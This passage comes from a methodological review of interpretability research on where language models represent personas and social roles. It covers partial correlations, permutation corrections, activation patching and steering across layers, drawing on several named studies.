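Suppose that an early and a middle layer both correlate at 0.60 with behaviour, and that the similarity of the personas' wording correlates with behaviour at 0.65. To find out what each layer adds to wording, a researcher can compute a partial correlation. With $L$ for the layer, $B$ for behaviour and $W$ for wording, it is

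$$r_{LB\cdot W} = \frac{r_{LB} - r_{LW}\,r_{BW}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{LW}^2)(1-r_{BW}^2)}}$$

The numerator subtracts the correlation that wording alone would produce between the layer and behaviour. The denominator rescales the result to the variation that wording leaves unexplained. If wording correlates at 0.80 with the early layer and at 0.30 with the middle one, then

$$\text{early: } \frac{0.60 - 0.80 \times 0.65}{\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.5775}} \approx 0.18 \qquad \text{middle: } \frac{0.60 - 0.30 \times 0.65}{\sqrt{0.91 \times 0.5775}} \approx 0.56$$

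The two layers looked equally good, but most of the early layer's correlation was due to wording. If each data point were one independent persona, a study would need about 120 personas for the 0.18 to be significant at the 5 percent level, compared with about 14 for the 0.56. (RSA needs a permutation test instead.)

The answer depends heavily on how well the study measures wording. Suppose the measure correlates at only 0.70 with the true similarity in wording, and its errors are random. The three correlations that involve wording shrink from 0.80, 0.30 and 0.65 to 0.56, 0.21 and about 0.46. The partial correlations become 0.47 for the early layer and 0.58 for the middle one. A poor measure of wording can therefore make an early layer look almost as good as a middle one.

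A very good measure of wording causes the opposite problem, because controlling for it can remove meaning too. A sentence encoder trained to recognize similar meanings will capture much of the social knowledge that words carry, so controlling for the encoder removes that knowledge along with the spelling. A partial correlation near zero therefore means that the layer adds almost nothing beyond the encoder, but the layer may still contain social meaning that the encoder also captures.

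### The lexical control for demographic groups

Robbani applied this control to his comparison of Mistral-7B with the Pew surveys. He measured wording by the distance between the groups' names in MiniLM, a small sentence encoder. The table compares this baseline with the layer 11 head that matched the surveys for all six types of group. The last column is the average over all heads in layers 0 to 7, with no control for wording.

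| Groups defined by | Wording alone | Layer 11 head | Layer 11 head, controlling for wording | Average head, layers 0–7, no control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Education and income | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Religion and party | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Race and party | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Race and ideology | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
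| Race and religion | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Wording alone reaches correlations of 0.21 to 0.64, so the concern about wording was justified. After controlling for wording, the head still has a correlation of 0.35 to 0.59 in five of the six types. The correlation barely changes for religion and party or for race and party, and it drops most for education and income. In the sixth type, race and religion, it falls to 0.23, which is not quite significant (p = 0.056), although a different head, in layer 28, still has a correlation of 0.41.

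Robbani reports the control only for the layer 11 and layer 28 heads, so his study can't show whether the weaker match in early layers goes beyond wording. The table gives some reason to doubt that it does, since wording alone matches the surveys better than the average early head does in all six types. Nobody has reported how well the best early heads still match the surveys once wording is removed.

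For education and income, the formula allows a rough guess. A head that correlates at 0.43 with the surveys has a partial correlation of zero if it correlates at 0.67 with wording. Robbani's figures imply that the layer 11 head correlates at about 0.8 with wording here (0.99 also solves the equation but seems unlikely). If early heads follow the wording at least as closely as the layer 11 head, an average one would have no positive correlation with the surveys after controlling for wording.

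The encoder is small, and Robbani notes that a stronger one would only make the control stricter. His significance test shuffles the survey results across groups, which breaks their link with both the wording and the head. This matters little for the five clear results, but it makes the borderline p-value for race and religion harder to interpret.

Comparisons between layers also need to account for reliability. If a layer gives different distances under different paraphrases, this noise will lower its correlation with anything else. The highest correlation to expect is roughly $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the reliabilities of the two sets of distances. For the layer 11 head this ceiling is 0.84 to 0.96, so noise explains little of its shortfall. Robbani doesn't give ceilings for early layers, which could have a lower correlation only because paraphrasing disturbs them more.

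The other check is for a direction that all activations share, which can distort cosine distances. Subtracting the mean activation at layer 17 lowered the correlation within each of the three types of group tested, for example from 0.455 to 0.375 for age and party. The correlation over all groups together rose from 0.185 to 0.301 because the subtraction put different types of group on a common scale.

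### Identical answers and matched prompts

In their test with identical answers, Qin and colleagues used 48 questions and rebuilt the axis from activations over up to 256 tokens of each prewritten answer. The roles stayed in nearly the same order at layer 18, with rank correlations of 0.934 in Qwen3-8B and 0.964 in Llama-3.1-8B. However, the role prompts kept their original wording, so attention could have carried forward either a governor's responsibilities or just the word "national". This control doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

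Qin and colleagues wrote a second set of prompts to separate social scale from tone. The prompts cover eight domains, such as healthcare and housing, at five levels each, with and without an urgent tone and with and without formal language. All 160 prompts are 51 to 58 words long, so length is an unlikely explanation. An axis built from seven domains accurately ordered the levels of the eighth, with average rank correlations of 0.887 to 1.000 across the two models and four token positions. This rules out domain-specific words as the explanation, but not level-specific words, because the level descriptions are the same in every domain. The highest level is always "one national authority", and the second lowest is always a neighbourhood group.

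From these prompts they calculated the share of variance due to scale, as a partial $R^2$,

$$R^2_{\text{partial}} = \frac{SSE_{\text{reduced}} - SSE_{\text{full}}}{SSE_{\text{reduced}}}$$

where $SSE$ is the sum of squared errors of a regression, and the reduced regression leaves out the terms for scale. Between the end of the role prompt and the identical answers, it fell from 0.937 to 0.036 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.743 to 0.153 in Llama-3.1-8B.

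The questions cause part of this fall. The role prompt comes before the question, so the question can't affect the role prompt's last token. Later tokens vary with the question, and the regression has no term for the question, so it counts all of that variation as error. In Qwen3-8B, the coefficient for scale is almost the same at the end of the question (3.18) as at the end of the role prompt (3.14), but the partial $R^2$ at the end of the question is only 0.553. Over the identical answers, the coefficient falls to 0.98, which suggests that the effect of scale also gets smaller, although units may not be fully comparable across positions. The rank correlation over these answers can still be good because averaging over 24 questions cancels most of the questions' influence.

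The same regression shows that tone considerably shifts a role's position on the axis. At the end of the role prompt in Qwen3-8B, asking for "formal policy-style language" moves a mid-level role upwards by the equivalent of 1.8 levels of social scale. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift is about 1.1 levels. The word "policy" also appears in every description of the highest level, so shared vocabulary may explain some of this shift. The regression can separate the effects of tone and social scale because the prompts vary them independently. Someone who looked only at a role's position on the axis could mistake a formal prompt for a more powerful role.

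Another control removed the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates the default assistant from other characters. The rank correlations stayed at about 0.95 in both models, so at layer 18 the order of the roles isn't a by-product of their distance from the assistant. An exploratory regression using word dictionaries on the models' outputs was less favourable and showed no significant effect of scale (p = 0.23). Qin and colleagues give this result little weight because they don't consider the dictionaries a clean measure.

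### Many layers, few personas

Testing 32 layers gives 32 chances of a false positive. If the layers were independent and none held a signal, at least one would pass a 5 percent test 81 percent of the time. Dividing the threshold by 32 would be too strict, because neighbouring layers are similar.

A max-statistic test takes this dependence into account. The researcher shuffles the persona labels, applies the same shuffle at every layer, recalculates the whole curve and keeps only its highest value. After $B$ shuffles, the corrected p-value for layer $\ell$ is

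$$p_\ell = \frac{1 + \#\{b : \max_k \rho_k^{(b)} \ge \rho_\ell\}}{1 + B}$$

where $\rho_k^{(b)}$ is the correlation at layer $k$ in shuffle $b$. The first layer above chance is then the lowest layer with a corrected p-value below 0.05.

Robbani used this test on all 1,024 attention heads. With shuffled data, the best head had an average correlation of 0.21 to 0.32, depending on the type of group. In one shuffle in twenty, its correlation exceeded a threshold that ranged from 0.34 to 0.46 across the types. With the real data, the best heads in Mistral-7B passed for all six types, but those in all three Qwen models failed for race and religion.

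Passing this control shows that a signal exists somewhere, but not that the best-scoring location is the right one. Robbani also split the groups in half 200 times and chose the best head using one half each time. For religion and party, the same layer 11 head was chosen 87 times, while for race and religion no head was chosen more than 22 times. A claim that personas emerge at exactly layer 3 would need a similar check.

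Each shuffle also has to repeat every step that used the labels. Qin and colleagues demonstrate how much this matters. When they kept the axis fixed and shuffled only the levels, the rank correlation had a p-value of 0.00005 in both models. When they rebuilt the axis from the shuffled levels each time, it was 0.13 in Qwen3-8B and 0.07 in Llama-3.1-8B. With 75 roles and thousands of dimensions, almost any division of the roles produces an axis that separates them well. (The axis's alignment with the main direction of variation among the roles did survive the stricter test, with a p-value of about 0.001.)

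The number of personas also limits the sample size more than the number of answers does. Qin and colleagues collected 90,000 answers per model, but only from 75 roles. If each persona contributes $m$ answers that correlate at $r$ with one another, $n$ answers are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

independent ones. Robbani's patching experiments had 240 items for each type, made up of 12 pairs of groups with 20 questions each. With a correlation of 0.3 within pairs, they would be worth only 36 independent items. When he treated the items as independent, patching layer 1 for race and religion had a corrected p-value of 0.0005. When he averaged within pairs first, the best layer was layer 8, with a p-value of 0.12. Ignoring the pairs would have produced an impressive early-layer discovery.

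When a probe is fitted, the prompts for any one persona should all go in either the training data or the test data, not both. Otherwise, the probe can score well by recognizing the persona's name.

### A minimum protocol for an early-layer claim

These steps apply to a study that claims an early layer tracks behaviour beyond wording. A study that claims only that the role can be read from that layer doesn't need the behavioural measurements, but it still needs the correction for layers and personas.

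1. Define the early layers, the token and the distance measure before looking at the curve, and report every layer.
2. Write each role both as a title alone and as a description without the title, with matched length and tone. Leave out any word that names the property under study.
3. Read the activations at a token that is the same for every persona, before the model has written any of its answer.
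4. Measure behaviour on separate questions, and use multiple choice for at least some of them so that a persona's habitual words can't affect the score.
5. Reassign the roles using the same words, in both orders, and check that the activations and the answers both follow the role given to the model.
6. Run the averaged embeddings of the role words, a sentence encoder and a second language model through the same analysis.
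7. Give the partial correlation with behaviour at every layer after controlling for each baseline, along with the layer's reliability across paraphrases.
8. Shuffle whole personas, repeat every fitting step in each shuffle, and compare each layer with the highest value from the shuffled curves.

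## Interventions on early layers

An early signal could pass every step of this protocol and still have no influence on the model's answers. Testing for influence requires an intervention. The standard one, activation patching, can succeed for a trivial reason in the early layers, because replacing the activations at a role word before the model has processed it is the same as changing the role in the prompt.

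### When a patch only changes the words

Suppose two prompts differ in a single token, "You are a nurse" and "You are a judge", and continue with the same question. A researcher runs the nurse prompt but replaces the embedding of "nurse" with that of "judge". Every layer then receives the same input as it would with the judge prompt, so the model gives the answer it would give to that prompt. The patch reproduces the persona's entire effect even though it is applied before any layer has computed anything.

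In later layers, the result depends on which tokens the researcher patches. If the patch replaces the whole residual stream at those tokens, its effect on the next token must start and end at the values below. Each value is a share of the difference between the two prompts.

| Patched tokens | Effect at the embeddings | Effect after the last layer | What the curve between them shows |
|---|---|---|---|
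| All tokens | 100% | 100% | Nothing, because it is flat |
| The role word | 100% | 0% | When later tokens have taken what they need from the role word |
| The last prompt token | 0% | 100% | When the role's influence reaches that token |

Patching all tokens has the same effect at every layer because each layer works only from the residual stream it receives, so replacing the whole stream replaces everything computed from it. Patching the role word after the last layer has no effect because the model predicts the next token from the last position alone. A large early effect at the role word is therefore certain whenever the role affects the answer, and it doesn't show that the early layers compute anything about the role.

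Patching the output of one component avoids this problem. If the researcher replaces only what the first MLP adds at the role word, the vector after the first layer is

$$h^{(1)} = e_{\text{nurse}} + a_{\text{nurse}} + m_{\text{judge}}$$

where $e$ is the embedding. The word "nurse" is still in the sum, so any change in the answer must come from what the MLP computed.

A researcher can also patch a later token that both prompts share. "You are a bank governor" and "You are a prison governor" have the same embedding at "governor", so patching that embedding has no effect. If patching the layer 3 vector at "governor" from the prison prompt into the bank prompt makes the model discuss parole, the layers below have added information about "prison" to that vector, and the model uses it. Those layers may only have copied the word across.

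Researchers can test when persona information moves from the role words to later tokens by blocking those tokens from attending to the role words from layer 9 upwards. If the persona survives, the first eight layers had already passed on enough information to sustain it, whereas if it disappears, the model still depended on attention to the role words in the later layers. None of the persona studies covered here used this test.

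### What the first MLP adds to an identity word

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, patched single components, mainly in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. They gave the model personas such as "an Asian student" or "a dumb student" and had it answer about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. They used 16 single-token identities, four each for race, colour, positive attributes and negative attributes, plus the default "helpful assistant". The personas had very little effect on performance. On average, the probability of the correct answer was 0.27 percentage points lower with negative attributes than with positive ones.

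For each of ten pairs of identities, they kept the questions that the model answered correctly as the first identity and incorrectly as the second. They then ran the second identity's prompt with one component's output taken from the first identity's run. They measured the effect on the correct letter's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability:

$$\Delta_r = \left[l_c(P) - l_c(C)\right] - \left[\bar{l}(P) - \bar{l}(C)\right]$$

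Here $l_c$ is the logit of the correct letter, $\bar{l}$ is the mean logit over all four letters, $P$ is the patched run and $C$ the unpatched one. Subtracting the mean gives credit to components that help by lowering the logits of the wrong answers.

The most consistent effects came from patching MLP layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11. The paper charts these effects but doesn't give numbers for each layer. In the first MLP layer, patching the identity token alone worked nearly as well as patching every token. Only MLP layers near the end of the network affected the output directly, so the early ones must act through later layers. Llama-3.2-3B gave similar results. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, patching the first attention layer and the 18th MLP layer also had strong effects, which remain unexplained.

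Poonia and Jain conclude that the early MLPs turn the identity word into a richer representation, which the middle attention layers then use. They found several attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 13, that attended more to racial identities than to other identities. When they replaced the early MLP output for "Asian" with the output for "good", these heads attended much less to the identity word. This is good evidence of a link between the two stages, but it doesn't show how much of the early MLPs' effect on the answers depends on that link.

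The 1B model does seem to use something that its first MLP computes, since "Asian" stays in the residual stream during the patch and the result therefore isn't just the effect of changing the prompt. But at the identity word, this computation can't depend on the whole persona. "Student" comes after "Asian", so the vector at "Asian" would be the same at every layer if the prompt continued with "elephant". The text before the identity word is also the same in every prompt, apart from "a" or "an". The first MLP's output at the identity word is therefore close to a second lookup table, with one entry per word. Poonia and Jain argue that the early layers must process meaning because the syntax doesn't change between prompts. This rules out syntax as the explanation, but the result could still come from the identity of the word.

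Patching MLP layers 2 and 3 has an effect when the patch covers all tokens, but patching the identity token alone has little effect after the first layer. The difference probably comes from later tokens such as "student", where the model can combine that word with the identity word. Patching "student" alone would test this.

The choice of questions also makes the results harder to interpret. Depending on the pair, only 71 to 300 questions met the criterion, or about 0.5 to 2 percent of the test, and nearly as many usually showed the opposite pattern. For example, the model got 203 questions right as an Indian student but wrong as a Brown student, and the reverse was true of another 203. These appear to be near ties between answers, where any change of wording can change the model's answer.

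Poonia and Jain found that patching in activations from the default assistant improved the answers of the Asian and White personas, and they inferred that the patched components introduce bias. But they had selected only questions that the default assistant answered correctly. The Asian persona had 262 such questions, and another 227 that only the persona answered correctly. Patching from a third identity would be a useful control. If activations from "dull" corrected the Brown student's answers as often as activations from "Indian", the patch would be breaking ties between answers, not transferring a persona.

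### Rewriting the whole prompt

The effect of changing the words is a more serious problem for *It's How You Ask*, by Van Koevering and Field (2026), which studied how users word their requests rather than personas given to the model. GPT-4 rewrote real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One has more of the features that sociolinguists associate with women's language, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?") and "we" instead of "I", and the other has fewer. Several models gave plainer replies to the first style, and GPT-4's emails were also slightly less formal (60.2 versus 63.1 on the study's formality score).

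To find where the difference arises, they took 1,034 pairs of prompts and ran them through Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers. One layer at a time, they replaced the activations for the women-associated wording with those for the men-associated wording. They measured the change in the next-token distribution with the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

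which is 0 if the distributions $p$ and $q$ are identical. Its mean is 6.4 to 6.6 in layers 0 to 7, 5.9 at layer 15 and 5.4 at layer 22. Van Koevering and Field conclude that the strongest causal contributions come from layers 0 to 7.

Replacing most of the words in the prompt would produce the same kind of curve, starting high and falling slowly as information moved to the positions the patch left alone. The highest value is at layer 0, where the model has done the least processing. The curve is therefore not evidence that layers 0 to 7 do anything special with gendered wording. The values within that range are also too close to rank, with 6.57 at layer 0, 6.40 at layer 7, and a standard deviation of about 3.5 across prompts.

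The effect is also suspiciously large for two requests for the same email. A divergence of 6.4 means that tokens from one distribution are, on a geometric average, about 600 times less likely under the other. The two prompts usually differ in length, so a token in one often has no counterpart in the other, and the study doesn't explain how the patch aligned them. A misaligned patch could create a garbled mixture of the two prompts, which would change the output a great deal at any layer.

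Even with a perfectly aligned patch, the divergence might mostly reflect how the reply begins. In an example from the paper, the reply to the direct request starts with the email's subject line, while the reply to the collaborative one starts with an offer to help. The next token therefore differs completely before the model has written anything formal or informal. To interpret the curve, a reader would need the divergence between the two prompts without any patch and the divergence after patching in another rewrite in the *same* style.

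They also trained linear probes to distinguish the two styles using activations averaged over all tokens. Accuracy was 50 percent (chance) at the embeddings, 96.2 percent at layer 1 and 98.8 percent at layer 5. The result at the embeddings is hard to believe, because the two versions of the email requests contain an average of 9.0 and 3.3 hedges, so their average embeddings should differ clearly. A probe that used only a final token shared by all prompts would produce the same jump from chance, so the jump may not show that the first layer creates the distinction.

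The study also compared the two styles with a more explicit cue, a request to sign off with a typical man's or woman's name. A probe at layer 5 recovered the name's gender with 71.7 percent accuracy, but the names had no significant effect on the replies. Van Koevering and Field take this to mean that the network encodes the names' gender but doesn't use it to shape the reply. However, the probe was for Llama-3.2-3B, and the paper's results on replies are for GPT-4 unless otherwise stated, so the comparison may involve two different models.

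### Thirty-two layers and twelve pairs of groups

Robbani patched Mistral-7B while keeping the words of the prompt in place. His prompts gave the respondent's identity as an answer to a multiple-choice question, so he patched letters such as "B" rather than words such as "Democrat". At those letters, he replaced the outputs of all 32 attention heads in one layer with those from another group's run, and he repeated this at every layer for all six types of group. He scored each patch by how far it moved the predicted answers towards the other group's real survey answers, compared with a patch at a random layer.

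In one analysis, he treated all 240 items of a type as independent. In another, he averaged the shifts within each of the 12 pairs of groups and ran an exact test on those averages. If patching had no effect, each average would be equally likely to be positive or negative, which gives $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ equally likely patterns of signs. The p-value is the share of these patterns that give a result at least as strong as the observed one. The table compares both approaches, with layers counted from 0. The p-values for the best layers are corrected for searching 32 layers, but those in the last two columns are not.

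| Groups defined by | Best layer, item by item | Best layer, pair by pair | Layer 1, pair by pair | Layer 11, pair by pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and ideology | 11 (p = 0.0005) | 11 (p = 0.066) | p = 0.77 | p = 0.0020 |
| Race and religion | 1 (p = 0.0005) | 8 (p = 0.12) | p = 0.016 | p = 0.27 |
| Age and party | 15 (p = 0.015) | 14 (p = 0.27) | p = 0.39 | p = 0.022 |
| Religion and party | 8 (p = 0.036) | 8 (p = 0.21) | p = 0.089 | p = 0.15 |
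| Education and income | 9 (p = 0.14) | 15 (p = 0.82) | p = 0.12 | p = 0.23 |
| Race and party | 14 (p = 0.18) | 4 (p = 0.52) | p = 0.033 | p = 0.11 |

For race and religion, the effect of patching layer 1 is not significant after correction when the results are analysed pair by pair, although layer 1 looks like a clear causal location when they are analysed item by item. The pair-by-pair p-value is 0.016, and correcting for the 12 tests in the last two columns requires 0.0042. Even 0.016 is too favourable, because Robbani first noticed layer 1 in a sweep that included race and religion. The effect is also small, moving the predictions by 0.0010, compared with 0.0026 for replacing the whole identity in the prompt. A patch at layer 1 did better than a patch at a random layer in five of the six types, which is a reason to test layer 1 in another model but not evidence of an early pathway.

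The result for race and ideology at layer 11 remains significant after correction for 12 tests. Robbani picked this layer before the sweep because it matched the survey data well, so he didn't have to correct for choosing it from among 32. Had he made that correction, the p-value would have been 0.066. The patch achieved about 42 percent of the effect of replacing the identity in the prompt, a shift of only about 0.007.

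Patching a single head at the same layer sometimes moved predictions the wrong way. For race and religion, inserting the output of the head that best matched the surveys across all types moved predictions slightly *away* from the other group's real answers on average, and it did worse than patching a random head in all 12 pairs. This wasn't just damage from a crude edit, because shuffling the numbers in the inserted vector changed the output about twice as much but in no consistent direction. Making the all-head patch at layer 11 five times stronger also moved predictions the wrong way in all three types tested. How well a location's representation of the groups matches the surveys is therefore a poor guide to what an intervention there will do.

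### A persona that one token cannot replace

Researchers can patch the last prompt token instead of the role words, but how much persona information has reached that token is an open question at each layer. *As X, Do Y* (Xu, 2026), a different study from *PersonaManifold*, examined this in Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, which all have fewer than 4 billion parameters.

The experiment used four prompts for each combination of persona and task. For a software engineer reviewing a database design, they are the engineer with the review, the engineer with a neutral task, "a thoughtful person" with the review, and the thoughtful person with the neutral task. If $h_{XB}$ is the activation for the persona with the neutral task, $h_{BY}$ for the neutral persona with the real task, and $h_{BB}$ for neither, then

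$$\Delta_X = h_{XB} - h_{BB}, \qquad \Delta_Y = h_{BY} - h_{BB}$$

are the separate contributions of persona and task. If the two simply add up, the activation for the full prompt should be close to $h_{BB} + \Delta_X + \Delta_Y$. Xu put this prediction in place of the real activation at the last prompt token and measured the KL divergence over the next ten tokens.

In Gemma-2-2B, with four famous personas such as Karl Marx and Yoda, the median divergence was 0.0004 at layer 6, 0.033 at layer 10, 0.371 at layer 14 and 1.371 at layer 18. The prediction was also good in the early layers of both Qwen models, and with eight longer descriptions of professions in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Xu concludes that persona and task combine almost additively in the early and middle layers near the start of the answer.

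The early values may simply reflect how little the substitution changes at those layers. The four prompts differ, but if they end in the same token, that token's embedding is also the same, and substituting it changes nothing. A few layers later, that position may still hold little information about the persona, so a wrong prediction would do little harm. Later layers can also draw on the persona's text, which is still in the prompt.

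To check whether the model's writing kept the persona, Xu counted how many of 24 answers contained at least one word typical of it, such as "scalability" for the engineer. The count was 16 with the normal prompt, 14 with the additive prediction at layer 14, and 15 with the persona's contribution subtracted at the same layer and token. It fell to 1 when the persona's text was removed from the prompt. Because the answers kept the persona even after its contribution at that token was subtracted, this check can't show that the additive prediction was right.

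The reverse experiment shows more. Xu replaced the persona's text with "a thoughtful person" and tried to restore the persona by inserting activations at the last prompt token. The median divergence from the real persona's answer was:

| Activations inserted into the neutral prompt | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 3.05 |
| Real persona activation, layer 14 | 2.64 |
| Additive prediction, layer 14 | 2.84 |
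| Additive prediction, layers 10, 12 and 14 | 2.81 |
| Additive prediction, every second layer from 10 to 22 | 3.04 |
| Additive prediction, every second layer from 6 to 22 | 3.01 |

The additive prediction closes about 7 percent of the gap, and even the real activation closes only about 13 percent, so errors in the prediction can't be the main reason for the poor result. Each new token of an answer can attend, at every layer, to the stored keys and values for the whole prompt (the KV cache). With the real prompt, the cache covers dozens of tokens describing the engineer. In the patched run, those tokens describe a thoughtful person instead, and only one position holds any information about the engineer. That position directly determines the first token of the answer, but for the other nine measured tokens, the model has to retrieve the persona by attending to it.

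Patching more layers at the same token doesn't help, because the missing information is at other tokens. Xu suggests that the widest patches do worse because overwriting a token's activations at so many layers disrupts the normal processing between them. A better test would insert activations at all of the persona's tokens, but at the embeddings this would just restore the persona's text.

### Several copies of the same information

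A null result from patching one layer doesn't show that the model ignores the information there. Suppose that heads in layers 6, 11 and 18 each copy "Democrat" to the final token, and the answer follows the majority. Replacing any one copy with "Republican" leaves two copies of "Democrat", so the answer stays the same. A layer-by-layer sweep would find no effect, even though the three copies together decide the answer.

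A researcher can check whether another layer holds a second copy of the information by patching growing sets of layers, such as 0 to 3, then 0 to 7, then 0 to 11. Robbani patched only one combination, layers 11 and 18, for age and party. The p-value barely changed, from 0.019 to 0.016, so there was little sign of a second copy in layer 18. He didn't try this for education and income, where it would be most useful because the model's internal map of those groups is among the best, yet no single layer has a clear effect.

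Harada and Hamada's neuron interventions in Llama-3-8B show that changing one layer can have very different results from changing many. For each Big Five trait, they picked the 30 percent of MLP units most selective for it. They raised the units for a target trait to the 99th percentile of their usual values, lowered those for a questionnaire statement's correct trait to the 1st, and checked whether the statement now counted as an example of the target trait.

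Raising the target trait's units and lowering the correct trait's units at layer 16, where the probe was most accurate, changed the probe's prediction to the target in more than 80 percent of cases for some traits. Most of this effect came from raising the target's units. Lowering the correct trait's units alone mostly spread the predictions across the other traits. But changing layer 16 alone almost never changed the label that the model generated. Changing the selected units throughout the model switched the generated label to the target in up to about half of cases, depending on the trait. Attempts to produce "agreeableness" or "negative emotionality" often produced "extraversion" instead.

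The edit's success with the probe is limited evidence, because the researchers edited units in the same layer that the probe read, which directly changed the probe's input. The near-zero effect on generated labels is more informative, because the trait was easiest to read in the edited layer. Either the later layers had other sources for the trait, or they made little use of these units. The larger effect of the model-wide edit is consistent with the model holding several copies of the trait information, but that edit also changed far more units. Harada and Hamada didn't separately test the early group of selective units, in layers 6 to 11.

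### Where steering works

In a 32-layer model, a steering vector added to the residual stream at layer 8 remains available to every later layer unless something cancels it. A vector added at layer 30 has almost no layers left to act on it, while one added at layer 1 passes through many layers that may transform it or not respond to it. The best layer for steering is therefore often in the middle, and would be even if the model normally wrote the persona much earlier or later. Because the researcher supplies the vector, steering can also work at a layer where the model never produces it.

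*The Steerable Self* compares three ways of steering the Big Five traits in small instruction-tuned Llama models. Adding the difference between mean activations could both strengthen and weaken a trait, and it raised the average judge score by about 25 percent at the best layer. The paper locates the useful directions in the early-to-middle layers. Steering along a probe's direction and removing a direction from the activations had no reliable effect on behaviour, although both peaked at the same layers as the first method.

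A probe can fail as a steering tool because it learns which differences are reliable, not which are large. Suppose that a trait raises one activation by 4 on average and another by 1, and that the two vary independently between prompts, with standard deviations of 4 and 0.5. The difference in means is (4, 1). A probe that divides each difference by its variance gets

$$\left(\tfrac{4}{16},\ \tfrac{1}{0.25}\right) = (0.25,\ 4)$$

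The cosine similarity between these directions is only about 0.30. Steering along the probe's direction would mostly change the second activation, while the trait mostly changes the first. Removing a direction can also fail because the model may have copies of the trait elsewhere. So even at a layer where probing and steering both work well, a probe's direction may not change behaviour.

Van Koevering and Field steered Llama-3.2-3B at layer 5, in the first quarter of its layers. At a strength of 15 towards the women-associated style, the model wrote hesitant text full of hedges. At 30, it repeated words endlessly. In the other direction, the output was already breaking down at 15. Steering an early layer can influence style, but the usable range is narrow, and the evidence consists of a few examples without scores. Qin and colleagues steered along the Granularity Axis only at layer 18, so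 their results can't show whether steering at layer 3 or layer 8, where the social levels are already in order, would have worked better or worse.

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) compared layers and components more thoroughly. They tested six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous, in Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) and Llama-3.1-8B. They computed persona vectors by averaging activations over the answer tokens, separately for the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. In the early layers, the persona's direction in the residual stream changes gradually from layer to layer. It changes abruptly after the attention output of one layer (layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B), then stays nearly constant through the final layer.

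Steering the attention output had a large effect mainly at two layers, and steering the MLP output had very little effect at any layer. Three heads in those two layers contributed most for all six personas. Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads. Steering only these heads gave better control than steering the residual stream. For the humorous persona in Qwen2.5-7B, the highest average trait score with coherent text was 60.7 out of 100 when steering the heads, compared with 17.8 when steering the residual stream after the MLP. Steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen2.5-7B and 9 of 12 in Llama-3.1-8B.

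They also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B uses such heads when a persona comes from the prompt. Setting the outputs of the top heads in layers 20, 15 and 19 to zero, one after another, sharply reduced the trait scores, while removing random heads did not. The model's coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable, so the heads seem fairly specific to style and persona. This is stronger evidence than steering that the model uses these heads, because it removes something the model produced by itself.

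The evidence against early layers is weaker. In the layer-by-layer comparison, Izawa and colleagues multiplied every persona vector by 2.5, and their formula doesn't equalize the vectors' lengths. Layers with shorter vectors were therefore steered less strongly. They chose which heads to remove partly from those steering results, so the early layers never had a comparable test.

The weak effect of MLPs here could be consistent with Poonia and Jain's finding that the first MLP matters, because the two studies intervened on different tokens. Poonia and Jain changed the MLP's output at the identity word in the prompt, while Izawa and colleagues steered the tokens of the answer. An MLP can add information to the representation of "Asian" where the word occurs, but only attention can carry that information to a token in the answer. In the same model, early MLPs could therefore process the role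 word while heads in the middle or later layers apply the result to each new token. To test this, a researcher could patch the first MLP's output at the role word in Llama-3.1-8B, restore the normal outputs of the three heads in layer 14, and measure how much of the persona's change remains.

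## Comparisons across model size and training

Most of the models in these experiments have between 28 and 36 layers, so layer 3 is at a similar depth in all of them. Outside that range, layer numbers can mislead, because layer 3 is 12.5 percent of the way through a 24-layer model and under 4 percent of the way through an 80-layer one. A persona signal that appears at layer 5 in the smaller model and layer 16 in the larger one is about a fifth of the way through both.

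### Layer numbers and relative depth

| Model | Layers | Layer 3 as a share of depth | First quarter ends at layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 18.8% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 12.5% | 6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 10.7% | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 9.4% | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 8.3% | 9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 4.7% | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 3.8% | 20 |

The first quarter of Llama-3.1-70B has more layers than all of Llama-3.2-1B. But more parameters don't always mean more layers. Gemma-3-4B has 34 layers, while Qwen2.5-7B has 28.

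Relative depth is the right scale only if models spread the same processing across all their layers. The processing might instead take a fixed number of layers, for example to combine "central", "bank" and "governor" and carry the result to the end of the prompt. If that always took six layers, the role would appear 25 percent of the way through a 24-layer model and 7.5 percent of the way through an 80-layer one, so it would seem to appear later in the smaller model.

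### Personality traits and political judgements

Harada and Hamada compared their Big Five probes within three pairs of models: Gemma 2B and 7B, Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, and Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B. The accuracy curves are very similar within each pair when plotted against relative depth. They contrast this with Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that larger models represent geographic coordinates more clearly. Harada and Hamada suggest that the results differ because coordinates require a model to memorize specific facts, whereas the wording of personality questionnaires is common enough for small models to learn well.

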